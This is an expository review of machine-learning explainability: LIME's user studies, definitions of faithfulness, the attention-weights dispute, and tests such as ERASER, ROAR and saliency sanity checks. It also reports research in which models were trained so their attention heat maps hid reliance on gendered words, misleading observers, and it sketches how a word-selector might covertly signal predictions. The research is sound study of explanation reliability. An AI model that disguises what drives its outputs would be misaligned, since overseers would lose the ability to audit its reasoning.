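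They trained one support vector machine (a classifier that learns a boundary between the classes) on the original posts and another on a cleaned version, from which they had removed many such features. To test both on other text, they collected 819 web pages on each subject. The original classifier scored 94.0% on the newsgroup test data but 57.3% on the web pages, where guessing would score 50%. The cleaned one scored 88.6% and 69.0%, so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

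The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw six documents with explanations of both classifiers side by side, up to six words per explanation, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. Four settings, with 100 participants each, paired LIME or the greedy method with random or SP-LIME selection of documents. In every setting, most participants chose correctly. More did so with LIME than with the greedy method, and more with SP-LIME selection than with random selection.

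Most participants said they had chosen the classifier that used more meaningful words. They could choose this way because the explanations differed between the classifiers. A program that ignored the models and picked out the most religious words in each document would have produced identical lists for both classifiers, and the participants would have had to guess. The explanations therefore had to be somewhat faithful, but not very, since the greedy method's explanations were good enough here even though it had missed many of the known features in the first experiment.

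A 2016 blog post that accompanied the paper, *LIME*, provides a little more evidence that LIME's lists were accurate on this kind of data. It explains one prediction by a forest of 500 trees, which gave "atheism" a probability of 0.57. LIME's weights for "Host" and "NNTP", two more header words, were 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words lowered the probability to close to the 0.31 that the weights implied. This tested LIME's weights directly on an opaque model, but only for one document.

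### Crowd workers improve a classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues next asked whether people without expertise could repair the worse classifier. Each worker saw ten documents, with ten words in each explanation, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words and retrained the classifier.

Ten workers took part in the first round, which produced ten new classifiers. Five more workers then saw the explanations of each classifier, which produced 50 new ones, and a third round produced 250. The workers never saw the web pages used for the final test and didn't know they existed.

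Average accuracy on the web pages rose, and rose more when SP-LIME chose the documents. Workers averaged 3.6 minutes per round, or just under 11 minutes for three rounds. With SP-LIME, each sequence of three rounds removed an average of 200 words. At least half of the workers had selected 174 of these, and all of them had selected 68. Later workers often made up for poor choices in the first round.

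This is stronger evidence than the choice between classifiers, because the researchers could measure the effects of the workers' decisions. Deleting words that a classifier hardly uses should make little difference to it, so the improvement suggests that the lists contained words the classifier relied on. It also shows that laypeople could read the lists well enough to act on them. However, the experiment had no group that deleted words without seeing explanations. Someone with a plain list of common words from the posts might also have crossed out "Posting" and "Host".

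### Huskies and wolves

For the last experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

In an experiment in the LIME paper, 27 people with a background in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled photographs as wolves or huskies. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The participants said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches that influenced each prediction, and answered the same questions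 again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each person had mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The second result is unlikely to be due to chance. The totals aren't enough to work out how many people changed their minds in each direction, but a sign test, which compares those two numbers, gives a p-value below 0.003 for any split consistent with the totals. For trust, the p-value could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.09, so that result is less secure.

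The design is a bigger problem than the sample size. The same people answered before and after seeing the explanations, and there was no control group. Some might have thought of snow because they looked at the photographs again, or because the repeated question suggested that their first answer was wrong. Seventeen of the 27 already distrusted the classifier after seeing two mistakes in ten predictions. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, add that the study needed a group with uninformative explanations, in case any highlighting makes people pay closer attention. When they ran a similar task with separate groups, three of the six methods tested helped people predict the classifier's answers, but LIME was not among the six.

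The study also had no good classifier for comparison. If explanations made people suspicious of every model, trust in this one would still have fallen, and that would have counted as a success.

### Helpful explanations and true ones

The 27 participants would probably have reacted the same way if someone had highlighted the snow by hand, without running LIME. The experiment shows that people can draw the right conclusion from a highlighted photograph. The evidence that the highlighting correctly showed what the classifier relied on is separate, and comes from how the researchers had built the classifier and from its answers on the 60 further photographs. Nobody has that evidence for a real black box, and an explanation that pointed to the wrong feature could be just as convincing.

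The experiments also did not measure in much detail what people had understood. The husky study asked people how they thought the classifier worked, so *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, is slightly harsh in recording users' mental models of the classifier as "not evaluated" in the LIME studies. But no participant had to predict the classifier's answer for a new case. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) later gave people that task, and LIME improved their predictions for tabular data but had no clear effect for text.

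All the human experiments also involved flaws that the participants could recognise. A layperson knows that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, and anyone can recognise snow in a photo. A doctor who reads that headache counts towards flu would find a flaw harder to recognise, because a plausible symptom may still have the wrong weight, or the model may not use it at all.

Within those limits, the results support the argument that accuracy on held-out data is not enough. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study whose participants looked at many of the mistakes a classifier made on the newsgroup data but did not notice the classifier's serious problems. People who knew nothing about machine learning could identify the better classifier from LIME's lists for six documents, even though that classifier's test accuracy was more than five percentage points lower.

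## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

A person who calls an explanation faithful could be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the explanation's outputs match the model's on the cases someone has checked, which is what TREPAN's fidelity score measured. A stronger claim is that they also match on nearby inputs, including ones nobody has collected, which LIME is designed to achieve. The strongest claim is that the explanation describes the process the model uses to get from input to output.

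Even if an explanation matches a model's outputs on every input, that doesn't show that it correctly describes how the model produces them. Take two programs that multiply whole numbers from 1 to 12. One looks up each answer in a table of all 144. The other adds, so for 7 × 4 it computes 7, 14, 21 and 28. Both give the same output for every input they accept. The explanation "It adds the first number repeatedly" is true of the adding program and false of the one with the table, but comparing their outputs can't reveal this.

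The difference matters when someone wants to repair or extend the programs. A misprint in the table makes one answer wrong, whereas a fault in the addition step affects many. To cover numbers up to 13, a programmer must type 25 new entries into the table, but in the adding program only has to raise a limit.

An explanation can match a model on all the available data and still fail to match it on nearby inputs. In a hypothetical town, everyone who earns more than £40,000 lives in the north postcode and everyone else lives in the south. One lender's model approves applicants who earn more than £40,000, and another's approves applicants who live in the north. The rule "approve anyone who earns more than £40,000" has 100% fidelity to both models on the lenders' records, but it is false of the postcode model, which would reject an applicant who earns £50,000 and lives in the south.

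Unlike the multiplying programs, the two lending models give different outputs on some possible inputs, so a researcher could tell them apart by changing income and postcode separately. But this means running the models on applicants unlike any in the data. The complaint that LIME's altered cases are unrealistic could also be made about these applicants, yet they are the only inputs that reveal the difference between the models.

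### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the model's reasoning process, then ask what such a process is and how to compare two of them. In 2020 they found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness. Researchers had devised tests for properties they thought a good explanation should have, and Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind those tests. They left it to later work to determine whether the assumptions are true, and none of the three holds in general.

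The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It follows that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's, and that a method of explanation is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions.

The multiplying programs are a counterexample to the assumption, because they make the same predictions by different processes. The corollary about decisions still holds, since a rule that gives 27 for 7 × 4 can't be a correct account of a program that gives 28. The corollary about methods fails, because under it a method that correctly reported "looks it up" for one program and "adds" for the other would be unfaithful, while a method that reported "adds" for both would pass.

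The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs.

Faithful explanations can differ between two nearly identical inputs, even when the model gives both the same output. Suppose a lending model approves anyone who earns at least £40,000 and checks for a guarantor only if the applicant earns less. Two applicants with guarantors submit nearly identical applications, but one earns £40,100 and the other £39,900. The model approves the first because of her income and the second because of his guarantor, so a faithful explanation has to give different reasons for the two approvals.

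Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, nevertheless make stability across similar examples a prerequisite for faithfulness. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for models whose behaviour changes gradually, but it would penalise a correct explanation of the lending model. Instability is a clearer fault when LIME gives different explanations in two runs on the same input, because neither the model nor the case has changed.

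The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Its corollary is that a heat map, which colours each part of the input by its importance, can be faithful under certain circumstances. Tests that delete the supposedly important words also depend on this assumption. The "not bad" example violates it. Adding "bad" to an empty text lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.4, but adding it to "not" raises the probability by 0.4, so no single number gives the contribution of "bad".

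### The dispute over attention weights

In 2019 two papers disagreed about whether attention, a common component of language models, provides explanations, and the disagreement depended partly on these assumptions. The models in these papers process a text in order and produce a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. An attention module gives each hidden state a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the model makes its prediction from the weighted average. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map and treated the highlighted words as responsible for the prediction.

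Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a model's predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

A rank correlation is 1 when two measures rank the words identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. For long film reviews, the correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure averaged about 0.44. For posts about hockey and baseball, it was 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other. It was much higher, at about 0.67 and 0.77, in simpler models that process each word without its context.

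To test the other condition, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and replaced the weights. In one negative review, the model gave the word "waste" a high weight and put the probability of "positive" at 0.01. A very different set of weights, which emphasized "was", also gave 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 in the classification tasks. For many texts, the weights they found were close to as different from the originals as is mathematically possible. The main exception was patients whom the model classified as diabetic, probably because a few words in their records were decisive.

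This result is less surprising because the hidden state for a word also summarises the words around it, as Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) explain in their survey, *Is Attention Explanation?*. The state at "was" may already contain the effect of "waste". If every hidden state would by itself give a probability of 0.01, any weighted average of them also gives 0.01.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from replaced weights. The module that computes a model's attention weights is trained together with the rest of the network, so the weights can't be varied freely, and Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention offers one possible explanation, so a rival explanation doesn't make it false.

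Jain and Wallace had already conceded that their alternative weights might be unlikely under the trained attention module. They also conceded that a prediction might have several plausible explanations, but thought a model should then highlight all of them.

Jacovi and Goldberg observe that Jain and Wallace relied on a different assumption from Wiegreffe and Pinter. Jain and Wallace applied the prediction assumption by comparing explanations of the same prediction on the same text. But the attention module gives only one set of weights for that text, and Jain and Wallace supplied the other. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore asked whether two complete, trained models could make the same predictions with different attention weights, a question about the model assumption.

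To find out, they trained adversaries, models rewarded for matching the original model's outputs while moving their attention weights away from the original ones. An adversary had to use one set of parameters for all texts, so it had much less freedom than a separate search for each text. On the long film reviews, one adversary classified as well as the original (an F1 score of 0.906 against 0.902). Its weights were clearly different, by 0.41 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. Adversaries for the other three datasets did similarly well. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention weights can be manipulated, but that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how much.

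Under the model assumption, attention is therefore unfaithful on these datasets. But the multiplying programs refute the corollary behind this conclusion. Training pushed the adversary away from the original model's weights, and it may have learned a different way of reaching the same predictions. If so, a faithful method should give the two models different explanations.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the weights were meaningful. They trained a simple model that processes each word in isolation and gave it attention weights from elsewhere. The table shows its F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

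| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentences from film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Except on anaemia, the original weights helped much more than the adversary's. This shows that the original weights pick out words that are informative about the task, but not that the original model relies on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe what they measured as a kind of importance that does not depend on the model.

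In another experiment, they forced the attention weights to be equal and retrained the models. On two news datasets, the F1 score fell by less than 0.01, and they dropped both datasets from the later tests. Attention weights can hardly explain a model's predictions if the model performs almost as well when those weights are all equal.

Later experiments provide better evidence than either paper, because the researchers knew what their models relied on. According to Bibal and colleagues, Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained models whose predictions depended heavily on gendered words, and penalized the models for giving those words attention. The models kept using the words, but the heat maps no longer highlighted them, and people who saw the maps wrongly believed the models were unbiased. Attention can therefore be badly unfaithful, at least when someone trains it to be.

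The survey also reports that the answer depends on the task. Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found that altering the weights made performance much worse in tasks with two texts, such as translation, but not when a model classified a single text.

*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still uses this argument, citing Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply to defend attention over the sentences of a legal case. It also checks how predictions change when the most heavily weighted sentences are missing.

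### Degrees of faithfulness

Researchers had shown many explanation methods, including attention, to be unfaithful by finding a counterexample to each. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this was unproductive because every method would fail such a test, and they called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. The model can reason in more ways than short explanations can describe, so the explanation must differ from the reasoning on some inputs.

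The argument applies to explanations that are simpler than the model. A full printout of a model loses no information, whether the model is a network or a ten-line rule list. An explanation can also leave out information without being wrong. For example, "It adds the first number repeatedly" leaves out how a multiplication program stores its running total, but it is true of every multiplication the program performs. The argument is stronger against methods like LIME, which use a fixed form of explanation, such as one weight per word, whether or not the model works that way.

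Jacovi and Goldberg proposed that researchers measure how faithful an explanation is, so that they can say when it is faithful enough to use. A method might be faithful enough for some models and tasks, such as film reviews, but not for others, such as question answering. Or it might be faithful enough in some regions of the input space, so that a user could rely on the explanation of one decision even if the method fails elsewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg left the exact definition as a challenge to the field.

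It isn't obvious what a degree of faithfulness would measure. If someone tells the doctor that LIME's lists of symptoms are 90% faithful, this could mean that nine patients in ten get a correct list, that each list accounts for 90% of what influenced the prediction, or that the list in front of her has a 90% chance of being correct. Jacovi and Goldberg ask for a measure of both "extent and likelihood", but these are different quantities and call for different responses. If one list in ten is wrong, the doctor needs to know which one. Counting correct lists also requires a standard for calling a single list correct, so we would still have to answer the yes-or-no question.

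Measuring how faithful a single list is requires deciding which of its properties count. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) distinguishes the size of a weight, which should reflect how important that part of the input is, from its sign, which should show whether that part supports the prediction or counts against it. The paper argues that existing tests examined only size. A list that gave headache a weight of the right size but the wrong sign, counting it against flu, would do well on those tests and seriously mislead the doctor.

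Agreement on outputs is the easiest thing to measure, but an explanation can match every output and still be entirely wrong about the process, as when someone says that a lookup table of sums works by adding. Researchers have also measured how well explanations help people predict a language model's other answers, but this measure has the same limitation.

Causes are a better candidate. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) redefines faithfulness as accurately attributing causality to the model. In the lending example, a researcher can check the claim "she got the loan because of her income" by changing her income and leaving her postcode alone. A degree of faithfulness could then be the share of an explanation's causal claims that are true, perhaps with more weight on the important ones. For the multiplying programs, though, changing the inputs reveals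 nothing, so the researcher has to look inside them.

### Matching the steps inside a network

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) offer a definition of faithfulness for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain neural networks by their internal mechanisms. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires their intermediate steps to match.

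A network computes in layers, and each layer produces numbers called activations. An explanation *E* is explanatorily faithful to a model *M*, over some distribution of data, to the extent that the activations *E* gives for each layer closely match those of *M*. The explanation must therefore be detailed enough to run, at least in principle, like a piece of code.

Under this definition, the degree of faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches the model's computation at each step. The definition also distinguishes the two multiplying programs. The explanation "it adds repeatedly" implies that the program will hold 7, then 14, then 21 before it reaches 28, which is true of the adding program but not of the lookup table. Researchers who explain circuits, which are parts of networks, use their own criteria, many of which compare only outputs.

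Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their definition on the premise that a network already contains an explanation for researchers to find. They call it the ur-explanation, the ideal account of the model's behaviour in terms of its learned internal structures. They adapt a well-known defence of scientific theories, which holds that the success of physics would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Likewise, they argue, a network's success on new data would be a miracle if its internal structure didn't roughly correspond to structure in the world. They use the same reasoning to argue that a researcher's explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation if it predicts the activations at every layer and those activations pass causal tests of what they represent. They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique.

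A network's success is some evidence that it has captured real structure, but the conclusion about uniqueness is weak because the same structure can have more than one correct description. Suppose a lending network takes an applicant's income and savings, computes two internal numbers, *a* = income + savings and *b* = income − savings, and bases its decision on 3*a* + *b*. One researcher says that the network represents the applicant's total funds and the gap between income and savings, and gives the total three times as much weight as the gap. Another says that it represents income and savings in a mixed form and bases its decision on 4 × income + 2 × savings. Both accounts reproduce every activation and output exactly, so they score equally under the definition, even though they disagree about which quantities the network works with.

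Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede points that strengthen this objection. They accept that a complete trace of the network's arithmetic, though exact, is usually a poor explanation, and any shorter explanation leaves something out. They also accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts and purposes of the person who wants it, and that people can interpret a network only to a chosen level of precision, on a chosen measure. If these choices help determine which explanation is best, the network alone doesn't determine a single target for explanations to match.

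Their definition compares activations, which don't determine whether the lending network represents income or total funds. This weakens a reply they could make, that the choices affect only which explanation suits a given reader and leave the ur-explanation unchanged. The definition is more useful for ruling explanations out. Neither researcher could claim that the lending network ignores savings, and nobody could claim that the adding program looks up its answers, because a lookup wouldn't produce the running totals 7, 14 and 21.

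## How faithfulness is tested

Researchers test a model's accuracy by comparing its outputs with the correct ones. They can rarely test an explanation this way, because nobody has a list of the model's real reasons to compare it with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that if researchers knew which features mattered to a model, they wouldn't need to estimate their importance.

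People can't tell which inputs a model used either. A doctor can say which symptoms indicate flu, but not which ones the model used, so comparing LIME's list of symptoms with hers measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness. They also reject tests that measure how well users perform a task with the help of an explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

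The ideal explanation depends on the reader. With a self-driving car, for example, an engineer may want a detailed account of a decision and the driver a short one (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019, *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*).

Many researchers have supported their explanation methods only with a few examples that look right. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and found that one in three offered only such examples. When an explanation looks wrong, examples can't show whether the explanation or the model is at fault. If a heat map highlights the snow behind a wolf, the method may have failed, or the classifier may rely on snow.

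The alternative is to change the input, the model or the training data and check whether the explanation fits what happens.

### Deleting the highlighted words

If an explanation names the words that mattered, deleting them should change the model's output, and keeping only them should preserve it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two scores. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for a text *x*, and let *r* be the words that the explanation highlights. Then

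comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone).

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's prediction depended on the highlighted words. Sufficiency measures how much the predicted probability falls when the model is given only those words, so a low value is good, and "sufficiency loss" is a clearer name. The table gives both scores for the review "not bad", using the probabilities from the worked example.

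| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency loss |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
| "bad" | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 |
| both | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 |

If the explanation may contain only one word, "not" is the better choice on both scores. In the last row, highlighting both words gives the lowest comprehensiveness, even though the output depends on both. Deleting "not" leaves "bad", which strongly suggests a negative review, whereas deleting both words leaves an empty text, which the model scores at a neutral 0.5. A word's effect depends on which other words remain, so a fuller list can get a worse score. Neither score depends on whether a weight is positive or negative.

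DeYoung and colleagues score a method that gives every word a weight by deleting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaging the results. They used attention, gradients, LIME and random weights to explain a network's predictions on film reviews. They also measured how well each method's ranking of the words agreed with the passages people had marked, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

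| Source of the weights | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people, but deleting the words that LIME ranked highest affected the model more. The contrast was greater on a dataset of yes-or-no questions, where attention scored 0.525 for agreement with people and LIME scored 0.073. On comprehensiveness, which measures the effect of deleting the top-ranked words, attention scored 0.010 and LIME 0.028. These results support Jacovi and Goldberg's view that agreement with people is a poor guide to faithfulness.

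LIME beat random weights on both erasure scores in all seven datasets, although its lead in comprehensiveness was tiny on the two where the model performed poorly. The test suits LIME because LIME obtains its weights by deleting words and recording how the model's output changes. A method designed to measure something else, such as the effect of replacing a word with a synonym, might do worse on ERASER without being less faithful. DeYoung and colleagues called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

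### Retraining after the deletion

A more basic objection to erasure is that the altered inputs are unlike the model's training data. A film-review classifier was probably never trained on an empty review, so its output for one may be arbitrary. When the output changes after a deletion, the cause could be the loss of important words or the unfamiliarity of the remaining text.

Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They started with a network that was 76.7% accurate at classifying photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network could not use it.

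Their test, ROAR (Remove And Retrain), therefore includes retraining:

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
2. Replace the top 10% with the average colour, and repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered dataset, five times to average out chance.
4. Measure their accuracy. The lower it falls, the better the method has identified important pixels.

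Hooker and colleagues compared the methods with a random ranking and with an edge detector, a filter that finds outlines without using the model. Three popular methods did no better than the random ranking, and usually did worse. These were the plain gradient; Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on a path from a black image to the real one; and Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals while computing the gradient. SmoothGrad, which averages the heat maps of 15 noisy copies of an image, didn't help. But squaring the 15 maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, did far better than the random ranking.

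ROAR solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs by testing a different model from the one the method explained. Suppose a lender in the hypothetical town where income and postcode always go together has a model that uses only the postcode. A faithful explanation would identify the postcode as the only feature the model uses. ROAR then deletes the postcodes and trains a new model, which uses income instead and is just as accurate on the lender's records. By ROAR's standard, the explanation has identified an unimportant feature.

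Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are removed, and they recommend looking for a sudden drop as more features are removed. Such a drop may show that the data contain redundant features, but not which of them the original model used. *GANMEX* (2020) observes that ROAR is more a test of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. ROAR also takes so much computation that *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used it only on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images.

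The same paper found that smoothing a heat map improved its ROAR result. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) tested this effect in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* by blurring heat maps from several methods on three image datasets. Blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. It did the same in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant of ROAR. Yet the blurring had no access to the model, so it could not have added any information about the model.

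That argument isn't conclusive on its own. Blurring can't add information, but it can remove noise, so a blurred map could rank pixels more accurately. Song and colleagues have a stronger result from maps that contained no information about the model. On a dataset of bird photographs, they deleted half the pixels either at random or in one randomly placed rectangle. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when the deleted pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a rectangle. A random rectangle therefore gets a much better ROAR score than random pixels, only because a large hole is harder for networks to fill in. The maps that did best in Hooker and colleagues' experiments also tended to remove whole objects, so part of their advantage may have come from the shape of the hole.

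### Scrambling the model

A saliency map is a heat map for an image. If the map stays the same when the model changes, it can't be explaining the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used this principle in two tests of methods that produce saliency maps.

The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and compares each new heat map with the original. The label test trains a network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about what the images show, so its heat maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

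The plain gradient passed, and so did GradCAM, which computes importance from a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed, because their maps hardly changed however many layers Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector. An analyst who saw the outline of a bird might think the network had recognised the bird, even though the outline came from the photograph.

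The signs of the Integrated Gradients scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the scrambling began, but the bird was still visible in the maps after several layers had been scrambled. The method multiplies a gradient by the difference between the image and a black image, so the shape of the bird shows through even when the gradient is meaningless. A person looking at the maps could easily miss a change that a rank correlation detects.

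*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later repeated the weight test and found that scrambling the weights changed the explanations from every method it tried that leaves the gradients unmodified. Guided Backpropagation modifies the gradients, which may be why it fails the test.

But the result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) ran the test on images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted the object that mattered and differed from those of a random network. Failing the original test therefore doesn't prove a method is useless on every task.

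Passing proves even less, since a procedure that used the network's weights to generate random noise would pass, because different weights would give different noise. The plain gradient passed both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests but did no better than a random ranking under ROAR. Low similarity after scrambling shows only that the maps depend on the weights, but *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes it as a sign that its maps highlight what the model really sees.

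### Planting the answer

Researchers can check explanations against a known answer if they build the model or dataset themselves. LIME's recall test used models simple enough to read, while the two-object images used constructed data. If the shape beside the digit is random, a classifier that names the digit accurately must be using the digit. This shows which object matters but not which parts of it, so a method could pass the test by highlighting the whole digit even if the classifier uses only one stroke.

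A third approach is to restrict what the model can see. DeYoung and colleagues tested two-part models, in which one part selects some words and the other makes the prediction from those words alone. They regard the selected words as faithful by construction, because the second part has no access to the rest. But the first part processes the whole text, and nobody knows why it selects those words. In principle, it could classify a review as positive and then select a particular word to signal this to the second part.

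Planting the answer in the data can also give the wrong result. Hooker and colleagues created data with 16 features, of which only the first four carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They treated a ranking that put the 12 uninformative features first as the worst possible explanation. When they deleted features in that order without retraining, accuracy soon fell, as if the ranking had been good. When they retrained, as ROAR does, accuracy held up until they began deleting the informative features, and they concluded that ROAR had given the right answer.

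However, their formula adds a shared source of noise to all 16 features. The best linear model uses the uninformative features to estimate that noise and subtract it from the informative ones, much as headphones use an extra microphone to cancel background sound. The original model therefore relied on the 12 "uninformative" features and failed without them. A retrained model could cancel the noise using the four remaining features. The planted answer identified which features were informative about the label, but the test without retraining better showed which features this model used.

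Planted tests are still the most direct evidence available, provided researchers have checked that the model uses what they planted. But as with LIME's recall test, success on a simple model may not carry over to a large one.

### When methods disagree

Real models usually have no planted answer to check an explanation against, and different methods often give different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of them, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

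The data scientists cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Suppose one method's top three symptoms are sneezing, headache and fatigue, and another's are headache, sneezing and fever. Two of the three symptoms appear on both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. No symptom holds the same position on both lists, so rank agreement is 0.

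They compared six methods: LIME, four based on gradients, and KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP, which imagines adding the features one at a time and averages the change each one makes over all possible orders. The amount of disagreement varied widely:

- For a network that used seven features to predict whether COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm, rated a defendant's risk of reoffending as high or low, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants.
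- For a network that classified news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.
- For photographs divided into patches, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For individual pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. On the defendants' data, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as a feature changes, while Integrated Gradients takes the difference in output between the case being explained and a reference case and divides it among the features. Because these are different quantities, they can rank the same features differently.

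Users rarely seem to choose between explanation methods on the basis of faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, with an adjustable degree of agreement. Users would see fewer contradictory explanations, but the explanations would still need a separate test of faithfulness because two methods can agree and both be misleading.

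### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines two mathematical guarantees that some methods offer. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a baseline set of reference cases. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

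Scores that satisfy completeness can still be misleading, even for "not bad". With the empty text as the baseline, SHAP gives "not" a score of 0.3 and "bad" a score of 0. These add up to 0.3, the difference between the model's output for "not bad" (0.8) and for the empty text (0.5), as completeness requires. But "bad" scores 0 only because its effect on its own and its opposite effect after "not" cancel out.

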